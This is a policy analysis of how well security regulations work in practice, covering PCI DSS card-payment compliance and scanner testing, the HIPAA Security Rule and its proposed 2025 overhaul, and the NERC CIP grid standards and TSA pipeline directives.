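Stricter requirements might explain more of the fall in 2018, the first year when every assessment used version 3.2, with its added MFA requirements. They can't explain the rise of more than 15 points in 2020, when the rules had barely changed. Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) blamed the low figure for 2019 on a lack of long-term strategy and leadership, and Verizon (2022) credited the recovery to better management. Management may have improved that much in a year, but a different mix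 of businesses could also have produced the rise.

In 2023, 38.5 per cent of businesses failed the check for required vulnerability scans, and about a quarter failed the check for installing security patches. Businesses have to repeat these routine tasks regularly, and many had evidently neglected them after passing an assessment.

### Was any breached company compliant?

In early 2009, soon after the payment processor Heartland disclosed a huge theft of card data, Visa defended the standard. It said that, according to forensic reviews of past breaches, "no compromised entity has actually been in full compliance" when its breach occurred (quoted in Dissent, 2009, *Pointer*, DataBreaches.net).

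Heartland and RBS WorldPay, another processor that thieves had broken into a few months earlier, both had certificates when they were breached. Visa then took both off its list of compliant companies. Electronic Payments International suggested that Visa might have done this more to protect itself in future lawsuits than to punish the processors. In 2012 Visa also delisted Global Payments, which had been compliant when it was breached and went on processing payments afterwards, according to SC Magazine. Target, the US retailer, was also certified when it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013.

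Visa's claim may still have been true. A certificate shows that a business complied on the day of the assessment, but a single late patch the following week can put it out of compliance. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the Target theft to insecure practices inside the company's network, so an investigator would have had real faults to find.

But the claim is poor evidence that the standard prevents breaches. In Verizon's interim checks, 72 per cent of businesses were breaking at least one requirement in 2019, and 86 per cent in 2023, so an investigator would probably have found a violation even at a business that had never been breached. To show that compliance protects businesses, Visa would have to compare breached businesses with similar ones that had not been breached, using investigators who did not know which were which.

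An investigator who arrives after a breach knows that some protection failed and has 417 test procedures for finding out which one. Some of these require judgement, such as deciding whether the company assessed its risks properly. If a company had followed every specific instruction and still lost its data, the investigator could conclude that its risk assessment must have been inadequate. It is therefore hard to imagine a breach that would force Visa to withdraw the claim.

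The verdict also affects who pays. Visa may waive its penalty if a forensic investigation finds no evidence that the company was breaking the rules before or during the breach, which suggests that Visa thinks a compliant company could be breached. The company therefore has a financial reason to dispute any violation, while Visa has an interest in defending the standard. Visa and the merchant's bank decide whether to hold an independent investigation. Nevada's liability protection could do little for businesses if courts accept the same kind of reasoning, because a business would lose the protection just when it needed it.

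### A flawed shop that passed

Rahaman and colleagues tested six scanning companies by building a working online shop with 35 security flaws and ordering scans of it. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws from outside. By the researchers' reading of the council's rules, a shop had to fix 26 of those to pass.

All six scanners found problems that the shop had to fix. The researchers fixed only what each company demanded and ordered another scan, until the shop passed. They then counted the remaining flaws.

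| Scanner | Yearly price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| Approved (two companies using the same system) | $2,995 and $495 | 17 | 18 |
| Approved | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| Not approved | $236 | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved | $804 | 7 | 25 |

Every company certified a shop that still had serious flaws. The best scanner left seven flaws that the shop should have had to fix. None of the six companies noticed that the shop let customers send their login details without encryption. They also missed two places where an attacker could type database commands into a login form, a common attack called SQL injection. A higher price did not guarantee a better scan, since one company charged $2,995 and another $495 for the same scanning system.

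Some of these failures were due to weak technology. Each scanner sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, and the researchers concluded that the scanners had looked for SQL injection but failed to find it. Other failures look more like leniency. All six detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two made the researchers fix it.

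The strictest scanner also wrongly flagged the shop's currency menu as a security hole, and the researchers had to change working code to get their certificate. A real merchant in that position might well look for a less demanding scanner.

Six companies are a small sample, and the researchers did not test the on-site audits that the largest merchants must have. But they also checked 1,203 live websites that took card payments, using a tool that looked for 17 flaws without disrupting the sites. Of the 1,203 sites, 1,031 (86 per cent) had at least one flaw that should have stopped them from passing.

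That figure depends heavily on one flaw. Sixty-three per cent of the sites loaded code from other companies without checking whether anyone had tampered with it. The researchers calculated its severity score themselves, and only one of the six scanners had required them to fix it. But 43 per cent of the sites had at least two disqualifying flaws, so at least that many would have failed even if the researchers had ignored this one. The researchers also assumed, reasonably but without proof, that most of the sites had passed a scan.

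They may have been right to treat the unchecked code as serious. Thieves now often insert malicious code into a shop's payment page and copy card numbers as customers type them. Verizon's report cites the security company Recorded Future, which counted 9,290 online shops infected this way at some point in 2022.

### Who pays the assessor

A merchant chooses and pays the scanning company that decides whether the merchant passes. Rahaman and colleagues point out that merchants who are tired of failing may leave a strict company for a lenient one. Most merchants need the certificate to keep their bank account and may see little benefit in a more thorough scan.

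The council tries to counter this incentive. Before it approves a scanning company, the company has to pass a test on a flawed website, and the council keeps changing the test so that companies can't prepare for specific flaws. It also warns or removes companies after merchants complain, but merchants are much more likely to complain about a scan that wrongly failed them than about one that was too lenient.

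The merchant's bank could choose the scanner instead and add the cost to its fees. A bank has more reason to want a strict scan, because Visa charges it for a merchant's violations. But banks would have to examine the results more closely than they seem to now. Rahaman and colleagues suspect that banks barely look at the reports they already receive, which is understandable when there are millions every quarter.

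### Two deadlines

In April 2015 the council gave businesses until 30 June 2016 to stop relying on SSL and early TLS, old encryption protocols with flaws that no patch could fix. That December it announced on its blog that it was postponing the deadline by two years, to 30 June 2018 (Gray, 2015, *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS*). The council had heard from retailers, restaurants and hotel technology groups, and said the change involved "a lot of business issues" (ATM Marketplace, 2015, *PCI SSC pushes back SSL-to-TLS migration deadline*).

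Payment processors still had to offer a newer protocol by June 2016, closer to the original timetable, so that merchants would have something to switch to. Card terminals could keep the old protocols even after 2018 if someone had verified that the known attacks did not work on them.

During the extra two years, a merchant whose scan failed because of the old encryption could give the scanning company a plan for replacing it, and the company would record an exception. The PCI Security Standards Council told these businesses to report the requirement as "in place" with a compensating control. Compliance figures from those years can therefore include businesses that had promised to replace the old encryption but had not yet done so.

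In May 2019, almost a year after the later deadline, 62 per cent of the live sites that Rahaman and colleagues tested still accepted TLS 1.0, one of the protocols that businesses were supposed to abandon. The scanners were probably not the main problem, because all four approved companies had made the researchers turn TLS 1.0 off. Some of the live sites may have had valid exceptions or kept TLS 1.0 for customers with old browsers. Others may have used an unapproved scanner, or a bank that never asked for the scan results.

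The PCI Security Standards Council did not postpone the main deadline for version 4. It introduced the version in 2022 and gave businesses until 31 March 2025 to meet the most demanding new requirements. The council confirmed that date when it published a revision, version 4.0.1, and McDermott Will & Emery's *New PCI DSS 4.0 Credit Card Requirements Effective April 1, 2025* described the rules as in effect the day after the deadline.

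One of these rules extends MFA to everyone who accesses the systems that hold card data, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Earlier rules focused on administrators and people logging in remotely. Another new rule makes online shops keep a list of the code running on their payment pages and authorise each item. Three years' notice probably made this deadline easier to keep than the encryption deadline, which first gave businesses 14 months. But the council can keep a deadline even if many businesses miss it, and Verizon's figures end before this deadline.

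### Making the less secure party pay

The card companies took a different approach to counterfeit cards. A magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, so a working duplicate is almost impossible to make. But the chip helps only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that can read it.

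Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* explains that from 1 October 2015, the cost of counterfeit fraud in US shops fell on either the shop or the bank that issued the card, depending on which had not adopted chip technology. If a customer had a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe, the shop generally paid. Previously the bank had usually borne the loss. Shops could keep their old terminals without having them certified as compliant, but they risked paying for the resulting fraud.

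The number of US merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 when the rule began to 1.46 million a year later, according to Visa's *One Year Anniversary of U.S. Chip Card Launch Marks Significant Progress* (2016). By March 2019 it was more than 3.5 million, about 75 per cent of US storefronts, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. Some shops would have bought new terminals anyway, and Visa had announced its plans in 2011, but the number nearly quadrupled in the first year after the costs shifted.

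Many shops had bought chip readers but couldn't switch them on until their payment systems were certified. While they waited in the queue for certification, they were liable for fraud. Visa eased the rules in July 2016 and stopped banks from charging shops for counterfeit purchases of less than $25.

Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) credits chips with an 80 per cent fall in counterfeit fraud at shops that had adopted them. Across all shops, counterfeit fraud fell 48 per cent between September 2015 and September 2018, according to PYMNTS's *Visa*. The smaller figure is the better measure of the overall effect, because criminals could take their counterfeit cards to shops without chip readers. Visa had noticed such a shift by early 2016.

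The two percentages give a rough idea of how much fraud moved to shops without chip readers. If counterfeit fraud at those shops stayed constant, the upgraded shops must originally have accounted for 60 per cent of the total, because an 80 per cent fall in that share would reduce the total by 48 per cent. If the upgraded shops accounted for more than 60 per cent, fraud at the other shops must have increased.

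This is still much better evidence than Visa's claim about breached companies, because it measures losses and the cause is easy to understand. The liability rule was also simpler to apply than the security standard. A bank deciding who should pay for a counterfeit purchase needs to know what kind of card and terminal the customer used, while an investigator deciding whether a breached company complied with the standard has to judge hundreds of details, often months after the theft.

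However, the rule gave businesses a reason to deal with only one kind of fraud. A chip can't protect an online purchase, because the customer types in the card number and the shop never reads the chip. Thieves who could no longer make counterfeit cards could still use stolen numbers online. Rahaman and colleagues cite an estimate by the research company Gemini Advisory that criminals compromised 60 million US cards in 2018, three years after the liability shift. Visa's figures cover only counterfeit cards in shops, so if much of the crime moved online, total card fraud must have fallen by less than 48 per cent and may not have fallen at all. European regulators addressed online fraud separately, by requiring stronger proof of the customer's identity for many payments.

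## The HIPAA Security Rule in US health care

The HIPAA Security Rule, which has applied to US health care for more than 20 years, is looser than the payment card standard, which requires shops to adopt a long list of protections with few exceptions. Under the HIPAA rule, a hospital can lawfully decide not to encrypt its patients' records after considering it. Some hospitals encrypted and others didn't, so researchers could compare them. The hospitals with encryption had more publicised data losses.

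### Required and addressable safeguards

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write national standards for protecting health information. HHS published the Security Rule in 2003, and most organisations had to comply by April 2005. The rule applies to health care providers, insurers and the clearinghouses that pass claims between them. A 2009 law extended it directly to contractors that handle patient data for these organisations.

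The rule labels its detailed safeguards either "required" or "addressable". Every organisation must carry out the required ones, such as giving each user a unique login. For an addressable safeguard, the organisation has to work through a decision:

1. It assesses whether the safeguard is reasonable and appropriate, given its size, its systems, the cost and the risks to its data.
2. If the answer is yes, it must adopt the safeguard.
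3. If the answer is no, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent measure, if a reasonable one exists.

Encryption is addressable for both stored data and data in transit. HHS considered making it compulsory for data in transit, but concluded in 2003 that small and rural providers had no simple way to exchange encrypted email with patients. A clinic that kept its records on one offline computer in a locked room could reasonably have decided that the lock was enough. A hospital whose nurses took laptops home would have found it much harder to justify leaving the data unencrypted.

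The rule requires organisations to verify that users are who they claim to be, but it does not mention MFA and lets organisations choose the method.

This design depends on the risk analysis, a required safeguard in which the organisation works out where its patient data is and what could go wrong. Without a good risk analysis, the organisation has no sound basis for deciding whether it needs encryption.

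### Rewards and penalties from 2009

Congress strengthened the rule in 2009 through the HITECH Act, a law meant mainly to speed up the move to electronic health records. The act required organisations to tell patients about a breach within 60 days. They also had to tell HHS and, for many breaches affecting more than 500 people, the news media. But the duty covered only "unsecured" data, so a hospital did not have to report the theft of a properly encrypted laptop if the thief did not have the key.

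Encryption remained addressable, but hospitals that went without it now risked expensive notifications and bad publicity. The exemption for encrypted data makes later breach figures harder to interpret, because a hospital that encrypts its laptops will report fewer breaches even if its staff lose as many laptops as before.

The act raised the maximum yearly fine for repeatedly breaking the same requirement from $25,000 to $1.5 million. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) reports that it also committed $19 billion to promoting electronic records. To qualify for the payments, doctors and hospitals had to declare that they had done a risk analysis and corrected the weaknesses it revealed. *13. Protect Electronic Health Information*, a help page for doctors from the software company SOAPware, shows that this was a yes-or-no question with no exemptions. The government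 was therefore paying providers partly to state that they had done something the Security Rule already required.

### What auditors found

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of HHS, enforces the rule. It investigates complaints and breaches, negotiates settlements and can impose fines. The 2009 act also required HHS to conduct periodic audits, which are more useful than investigations for measuring compliance because they include organisations that nobody has complained about.

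In 2016 and 2017, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) audited 166 randomly selected providers, insurers and clearinghouses, along with 41 contractors. It checked 63 of the 166 on security and the others on privacy and breach notification. The security results, published in OCR's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), were poor.

| Rating | Risk analysis | Acting on the risks |
|---|---|---|
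| 1: In compliance | 0 | 2 |
| 2: Substantially in compliance | 9 | 2 |
| 3: Inadequate attempt | 20 | 15 |
| 4: Negligible effort | 21 | 28 |
| 5: No evidence of a serious attempt | 13 | 16 |

Only 14 per cent of the sample of 63 had a substantially adequate risk analysis, and 6 per cent were adequately managing the risks. The true figure for risk analysis is plausibly between about 8 and 25 per cent, and even 25 per cent would be very low for a basic requirement more than ten years old.

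Some organisations may have been safer than their ratings suggest. OCR judged them on documents they had ten business days to send, and 20 organisations said they had misunderstood the law or the request. But it is hard to excuse the organisation that sent a description of a patient's prescription coverage, or those that sent template manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them.

Organisations with partial evidence that they were managing risks often submitted the analysis they had done to qualify for the electronic records payments. OCR found these analyses incomplete because they left out patient data stored outside the certified record system. Some organisations had planned to encrypt data but had done it late or not at all.

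The audits examined only 8 of the 180 requirements in OCR's audit guide, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (November 2024). Two of the eight concerned security, and neither was a technical safeguard such as access control or encryption. OCR had planned to follow the document checks with full on-site audits, but it ran out of money. At the time of the report, it had done no audits of any kind since 2017.

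OCR also did little about the failures it found. It identified more than 70 organisations with serious problems but opened follow-up reviews of only three, one of them about security. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that OCR ensure organisations corrected their faults. OCR replied that it could not force them to, because they could choose to pay a fine instead. It had asked Congress for the power to seek court orders. The inspector general answered that an organisation that pays a fine must still obey the rule, which is legally correct but makes little difference if nobody checks that it does.

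### Encryption and lost patient data

Miller and Tucker studied 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008, before the federal notification rule. They combined a yearly industry survey, which asked whether each hospital used encryption, with a list of publicised data losses compiled by volunteers. Hospitals used encryption in about half of the hospital-years in the data.

In an average year, 1.9 per cent of hospitals had a publicised loss. Allowing for size, finances and other technology, hospitals with encryption were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.65).

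Hospitals with more sensitive data might be more likely both to buy encryption and to lose data. To account for this, Miller and Tucker used differences between state breach-disclosure laws. Some states exempted all encrypted data, which gave hospitals a reason to buy encryption that was presumably unrelated to their risk of losing data. The share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38 to 52 per cent in states that passed such an exemption, and from 50 to 54 per cent in states whose new laws had no blanket exemption. Using only the adoption that these exemptions seemed to cause, Miller and Tucker estimated that encryption raised the yearly chance of a publicised data loss by 1.5 percentage points.

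This could happen in several ways. Staff may take less care of a laptop they believe is secure, and managers may pay less attention to which employees can open patient records. Encryption does not stop a dishonest employee who has legitimate access. The increase was concentrated in fraud and lost equipment, with no clear change in theft. Staff can also defeat encryption by accident. In 2006, a thief stole a Detroit nurse's laptop that held data on 28,400 patients, and the nurse had kept the username and password with it.

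A simpler explanation for part of the result is that encryption protects the data on a lost laptop but does not prevent the loss. The study counts a lost machine the same way whether or not it was encrypted, so it cannot show whether encryption reduced harm to patients. Miller and Tucker acknowledge that it probably did when thieves took data. The survey also did not measure how much of their data hospitals encrypted, so some of the laptops lost by "encrypting" hospitals may have been unencrypted.

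The larger estimate is hard to accept at face value. If half of hospitals used encryption and 1.9 per cent of all hospitals had a loss, an effect of 1.5 percentage points implies yearly rates of roughly 1.2 per cent without encryption and 2.7 per cent with it, so carelessness would have to more than double the risk. Miller and Tucker suggest that hospitals that bought encryption for the legal exemption may have set it up less thoroughly than hospitals that wanted it anyway, which would make the effect larger in this group. If so, the exemption had the same weakness as a mandate that raises adoption among organisations with little interest in using the technology well.

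The threat has also changed. Lost equipment and theft caused 78 per cent of the publicised medical data losses in the study, while hackers caused only 2 per cent. In 2023, hacking accounted for 77 per cent of the large breaches reported to OCR. The study's finding is therefore weak evidence of whether encryption or MFA would help against today's attackers.

### Compliance, voluntary spending and later breaches

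Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson examined compliance more directly in several studies. Their *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), which used data from 243 hospitals, found that compliance made no difference to actual security at hospitals with mature security operations. Compliance did help the worst hospitals, according to *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution*, an account of their work by the security consultancy Kroll. That pattern makes sense, because a hospital that already does more than a basic checklist requires has little to gain from following it. But the study measured hospitals' perceptions of their own compliance, and OCR's audits suggest that many organisations misjudge theirs.

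Kwon and Johnson's next study followed 2,386 hospitals over five years. It used a survival model, as Edwards did for software flaws, to estimate how security spending affected the rate of breaches. Johnson explained in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that hospitals that invested before a breach had lower failure rates than those that invested in response to one. They also found that outside pressure weakened the benefit of early investment, so voluntary investment did more good.

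This is some of the best support for the idea that organizations use a technology better when they choose to adopt it than when they are forced to. It does not prove that the pressure caused the difference. Hospitals that invest early may have better managers, and a hospital that has just had a breach has already shown that its security was weak.

The payments for electronic records allowed a stronger test. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) compared hospitals that had declared they met the programme's first-stage standards with similar hospitals that had not. They compared the change in breaches in each group, so fixed differences between the groups should not distort the result. The hospitals that declared had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not keep improving the following year. Their accidental internal breaches rose in the short term and later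 fell. Declaring was not linked to deliberate breaches by insiders.

The early rise in accidents could be due to staff learning a new record system, or to the system making mistakes easier to notice. The study can't separate the effect of the risk analysis from that of the new software, because hospitals needed both to get paid. It does suggest that self-attestation can improve security somewhat when payment depends on it, even though OCR later found many of the underlying analyses too narrow.

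### Security for show

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues tried to distinguish hospitals that made security part of their daily work from those that adopted it mainly for appearances. They followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and counted 938 breaches. They measured security investment by counting the types of security technology each hospital had, such as encryption, firewalls and intrusion detection.

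The researchers used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups with different breach trends. They called the group with the steeply rising trend "symbolic" adopters and the other "substantive" adopters, although nobody had observed how the hospitals used these technologies. Smaller, older, for-profit and religious hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group, while teaching hospitals and members of large hospital chains were more likely to be in the substantive one.

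By 2013, the model's estimate of the yearly chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher for the symbolic group. Only 2.1 per cent of all hospitals had a breach that year, so a group with a risk of 38 per cent or more could contain at most about one hospital in 18. The study therefore seems to have identified a small set of hospitals with very bad records, and its results aren't evidence that symbolic adoption is common.

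In the symbolic group, each additional security technology was associated with the odds of a breach growing about 6 per cent faster per year. In the substantive group, the figure was about 2 per cent and could have been zero. The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. Across all hospitals, those with more security technology had more breaches, perhaps because they had more data worth stealing or were better at detecting intrusions.

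The argument is also partly circular, because the model used breaches to form the groups and one group would therefore be expected to have more of them. The hospital characteristics that predicted group membership are independent evidence, but a small, old hospital might have more breaches because it is short of money, even if its staff take security seriously. Angst and colleagues also counted a breach at a hospital chain as a breach at every member hospital. This more than doubles the number of affected hospitals compared with an earlier count for 2005 to 2010 and may have shaped the trends.

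None of these studies isolates the effect of MFA, which matters more now that most large breaches involve hacking.

### The Change Healthcare attack

In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to log in to a remote-access portal at Change Healthcare, a clearinghouse that processed a large share of US medical claims. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication (MFA). Nine days later the attackers launched ransomware, and the company shut down systems that pharmacies and hospitals across the country relied on for payment. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, paid a ransom of $22 million. The breach affected about 190 million people, more than any other in US health care.

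The Security Rule did not explicitly require MFA on the portal, but it required Change to verify users' identities and reduce its risks to a reasonable level. It would be hard to argue that in 2024 a password alone was reasonable protection for so much data, so the company may well have broken this flexible rule. But the rule left investigators to settle that question after the attack. If it had named MFA, anyone with access to the portal's login page could have seen the violation beforehand.

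A legal requirement to use MFA might still not have prevented the attack. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that company policy already required MFA on systems reachable from outside. UnitedHealth had bought Change in 2022 and was still upgrading Change's technology, and it missed a server. An accurate inventory and regular external scans would have been more likely to find that server than another written policy.

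OCR's audits were also poorly suited to finding it. They checked no technical safeguards, and only one of the 166 organisations in the main sample was a clearinghouse. Random selection is a good way to estimate average compliance, but it will usually miss the few companies whose failure would disrupt the whole industry.

### The 2025 proposal

HHS proposed a much stricter rule on 27 December 2024 and published it on 6 January 2025. It would abolish the addressable category and make encryption and MFA compulsory, with exceptions for emergencies, some older medical devices, and systems that can't support them, provided the owner has a plan to replace those systems. Patients could still ask for unencrypted copies of their records. The proposal would also require inventories, network maps, vulnerability testing and closer supervision of contractors, according to *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed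 Until 2027*, a summary by the law firm Clark Hill.

Organisations would generally have 240 days to comply after the final rule is published. The card council gave businesses about three years to meet the hardest requirements in version 4 of its standard.

HHS estimated that the rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or $33 billion in total. It calculated that the rule would pay for itself by reducing the number of people affected by breaches by 7 to 16 per cent. Bright Defense's *HIPAA Rule Rewrite Puts Cyber Controls On The Clock* reports that large breaches affected more than 167 million people in 2023, so 16 per cent would be about 27 million. Preventing one attack as large as the one on Change Healthcare would protect far more people than that, but such attacks are rare, and the hospital studies provide no good estimate of how many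 breaches the new requirements would prevent.

HHS's calculation may also undercount the benefits, because ransomware harms patients by interrupting their care. Researchers who linked hospital attacks to Medicare claims found that deaths rose by 34 to 38 per cent among patients already in hospital when an attack began, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

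Health care organisations objected strongly. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. In December 2025, 57 hospitals and health systems asked the health secretary to withdraw the proposal, according to the web guide *HIPAA Security Rule 2026 Proposed Changes*. Small and rural providers were especially worried about the cost of encryption and MFA.

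HHS had argued in the proposal that encryption was cheap and widely available, so its reason for making encryption optional in 2003 no longer applied. A specific instruction may also be easier for a small clinic to follow than the current rule. Turning on MFA in a commercial email service takes much less expertise than writing a sound risk analysis, which most of the audited organisations failed to do. The argument that specific instructions are easier to follow is weaker for a rural hospital with old equipment, which might have to replace machines or write plans for replacing them.

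Makers of health record software raised a different problem. The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations", without naming the standards or the sources. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) says the association understands why OCR chose this wording but is concerned that the terms are undefined. Vague wording can keep a rule from locking in outdated methods, such as NIST's old password advice. But HHS could avoid both vagueness and outdated methods by requiring the current version of a named standard, as Nevada did with the card rules.

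### Waiting for a final rule

HHS had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026. It has since moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) thinks HHS is more likely to finish a revised or consolidated version than to adopt the proposal as written. Until then, the existing rule remains in force and encryption remains addressable.

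If HHS meets the July 2027 date and keeps the 240-day period, organisations would have to comply by about March 2028, four years after the Change Healthcare attack. But the final rule could take much longer, as HHS finished a separate update to HIPAA's privacy rule in November 2026, five years and 11 months after proposing it (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). At that pace, the final security rule would appear in December 2030.

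## Security rules for power grids, pipelines and water systems

HHS's proposal would exempt some older medical devices from encryption and MFA because the devices can't support them. Power grids, pipelines and water systems are full of similar equipment, much of which controls something physical, such as a turbine or a valve. US electricity companies have had to follow security standards since 2008. Pipeline operators received emergency orders in 2021 and said some were impossible to carry out. Water utilities still have few federal security requirements, although attackers disrupted some utilities in the summer of 2026.

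### Why control systems are hard to secure

Engineers call the computers that run physical equipment operational technology, to distinguish them from office information technology. A common example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or motors on and off. Utilities may keep this equipment for decades, so some of it is older than the protections a new rule might require.

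A patch that goes wrong on a programmable logic controller (PLC) may stop a pump or leave staff unable to see the pressure in a pipe, while on an office laptop it may lose somebody a morning's work. Even a patch that works can require a shutdown, which the operator has to plan around the demand for power, fuel or water.

*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who write, apply or audit the security standards for the US power grid, or advise companies on them. Thirteen said it is hard to change equipment that has to run around the clock. One warned that removing controllers can be dangerous even when a generating unit is idle.

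A two-week patching deadline would force some operators to choose between breaking the rule and interrupting service. Operators can often protect an unpatched machine in other ways, such as disconnecting it from the internet and the office network, but the rule would have to accept those measures in place of a patch.

### How the grid's standards are written

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began as a voluntary body after a huge blackout in 1965. A 2005 law allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to put one organization in charge of mandatory standards, and FERC chose NERC. The security standards, known as NERC CIP (for "critical infrastructure protection"), became mandatory in 2008. The 14 current standards cover large power plants and long-distance transmission but not local distribution, and they are strictest for systems whose failure could do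 the most damage to the grid.

Teams of volunteers, mostly from utilities and their suppliers, draft each standard. The industry votes on it, and FERC approves it or orders changes. One interviewee said it can take two to four years for a standard to go into effect.

The slow process lets engineers catch dangerous mistakes. For example, some small generators can start without outside power, so grid operators need them to restore electricity after a total blackout. An interviewee who had helped draft standards said the full cost of compliance could put these generators out of business, which would make the grid less reliable.

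Industry involvement also lets companies protect themselves. Another interviewee had seen people from small utilities join drafting teams just to keep their own low-impact systems out of a standard. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) argues that the old justifications for industry self-regulation, including the claim that the industry's interests match the public's, no longer hold. The paper covers grid reliability in general, but the interviewee's story is an example of those interests differing.

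In *Beyond regulatory capture*, Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue that worrying only about industry control of regulators limits our understanding of expertise. According to Sahin and colleagues' summary of their account, regulators and companies worked out the grid standards together, which helped bridge the divide between office IT specialists and control-system engineers. If so, the slow process both improved the text of the standards and trained some of the people who would have to apply them.

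### Audits, fines and evasion

Regional bodies audit the utilities, which can be fined for violations. One interviewee recalled a fine of about $10 million for Duke Energy, a large power company, and said it got the whole industry's attention. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees thought fines were essential, and 12 thought they were not enough of a deterrent.

Many of the rules are prescriptive and allow no errors. For instance, utilities must look for new security patches every 35 days and document that they have done so. An interviewee pointed out that a utility that gets this kind of work right 99.9 per cent of the time is still breaking the rules. If it has 5,000 such tasks to document in a year, it will have about five violations to report.

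The interviewees said utilities most often break the rules that require constant work, such as patching and recording changes to equipment. Businesses that take card payments have the same trouble. Preparing for an audit also takes staff away from security work. One company spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person.

Detailed rules can also go out of date. The grid standards still require passwords to have at least eight characters, mix several character types and be changed regularly, much like NIST's old password advice. But small utilities often want detailed instructions because they don't have experts to design protections for them. Seven interviewees said flexible rules suit large utilities better.

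All 22 said the standards gave the industry a baseline of security. But they had all built careers around the standards, and most had worked on applying them, so their agreement is weak evidence that the standards prevent attacks.

Incident reports can't settle the question either. Utilities have to report attempted break-ins, but the standards don't define an attempt clearly. One interviewee said there were hundreds or thousands a day, so a utility could report many trivial events or none at all. Eight interviewees said distrust of the authorities discouraged prompt reporting.

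Rules that cover only certain equipment also give companies a reason to say they don't have any. In April 2009, when companies still decided for themselves which assets were critical, NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 31 per cent of survey respondents had identified a critical asset. Some of those that reported none were probably right, since a small company may own nothing that could endanger the wider grid. NERC later replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria.

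A company can also change its equipment to escape a rule. NERC's newest standard, CIP-015, covers medium-impact systems only if they have a certain kind of outside network connection. A utility could avoid the standard by removing that connection. This might improve security by making the system harder for attackers to reach, but the utility might also lose the ability to monitor and repair it remotely.

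### A monitoring rule with deadlines years away

CIP-015 requires utilities to watch the traffic inside their most important control networks. The older standards concentrate on keeping attackers out. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) explains that under those standards, someone with trusted access, such as a supplier, could bring an attack inside and then move from machine to machine unseen.

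The standard has three main requirements:

- **Monitoring:** Utilities must detect and evaluate unusual activity on the network.
- **Records:** They must keep the data connected with that activity.
- **Protection:** They must stop anyone from deleting or changing the data without permission.

Looking for unusual activity could catch new attacks that EINSTEIN's signatures would miss. It should be easier on control systems, because many of them exchange the same few kinds of message all day. But the standard lets each utility choose its method and sets no target for the share of attacks detected. An interviewee also predicted arguments over what counts as "anomalous" traffic.

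FERC ordered the standard in January 2023, NERC submitted it in June 2024 and FERC approved it in June 2025. Its requirements become enforceable on 1 October 2028, according to Brooks's *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved*, an article from the industrial security company Dragos. Many operators will have another two years, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC finalizes new internal network security monitoring requirements for bulk electric systems*. They could take more than seven and a half years from FERC's order to comply.

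Some of that time is necessary. An interviewee said getting a budget approved and buying and installing new tools can take a couple of years. But some of the delay came from poor drafting. FERC's 2023 order said the monitoring should cover the "CIP-networked environment" without defining the term. NERC took it to mean the area inside each network's security perimeter. In 2025 FERC said the term also included systems outside the perimeter that control access to it, such as those managing logins and door locks, and gave NERC 12 months to extend the standard.

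FERC has since approved the wider version, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*. Dragos sells this kind of monitoring, so it benefits from a broad rule. A utility that started early may now have to redesign a system it planned around the first version.

### Emergency orders for pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) could act much faster after the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021. By law, it can impose security rules without asking for comments if it decides it must act immediately. A board of officials from several departments then has 30 days to approve or reject the rules, according to *TSA Is Taking Steps to Enhance Cybersecurity, but Additional Actions Are Needed* (Sherman, 2024), testimony to Congress on GAO's findings.

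TSA's first directive took effect on 28 May 2021, three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack. It required critical pipeline operators to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, assess their weaknesses and report incidents within 12 hours, a limit TSA later extended to 24. Operators could do all this without changing their control equipment.

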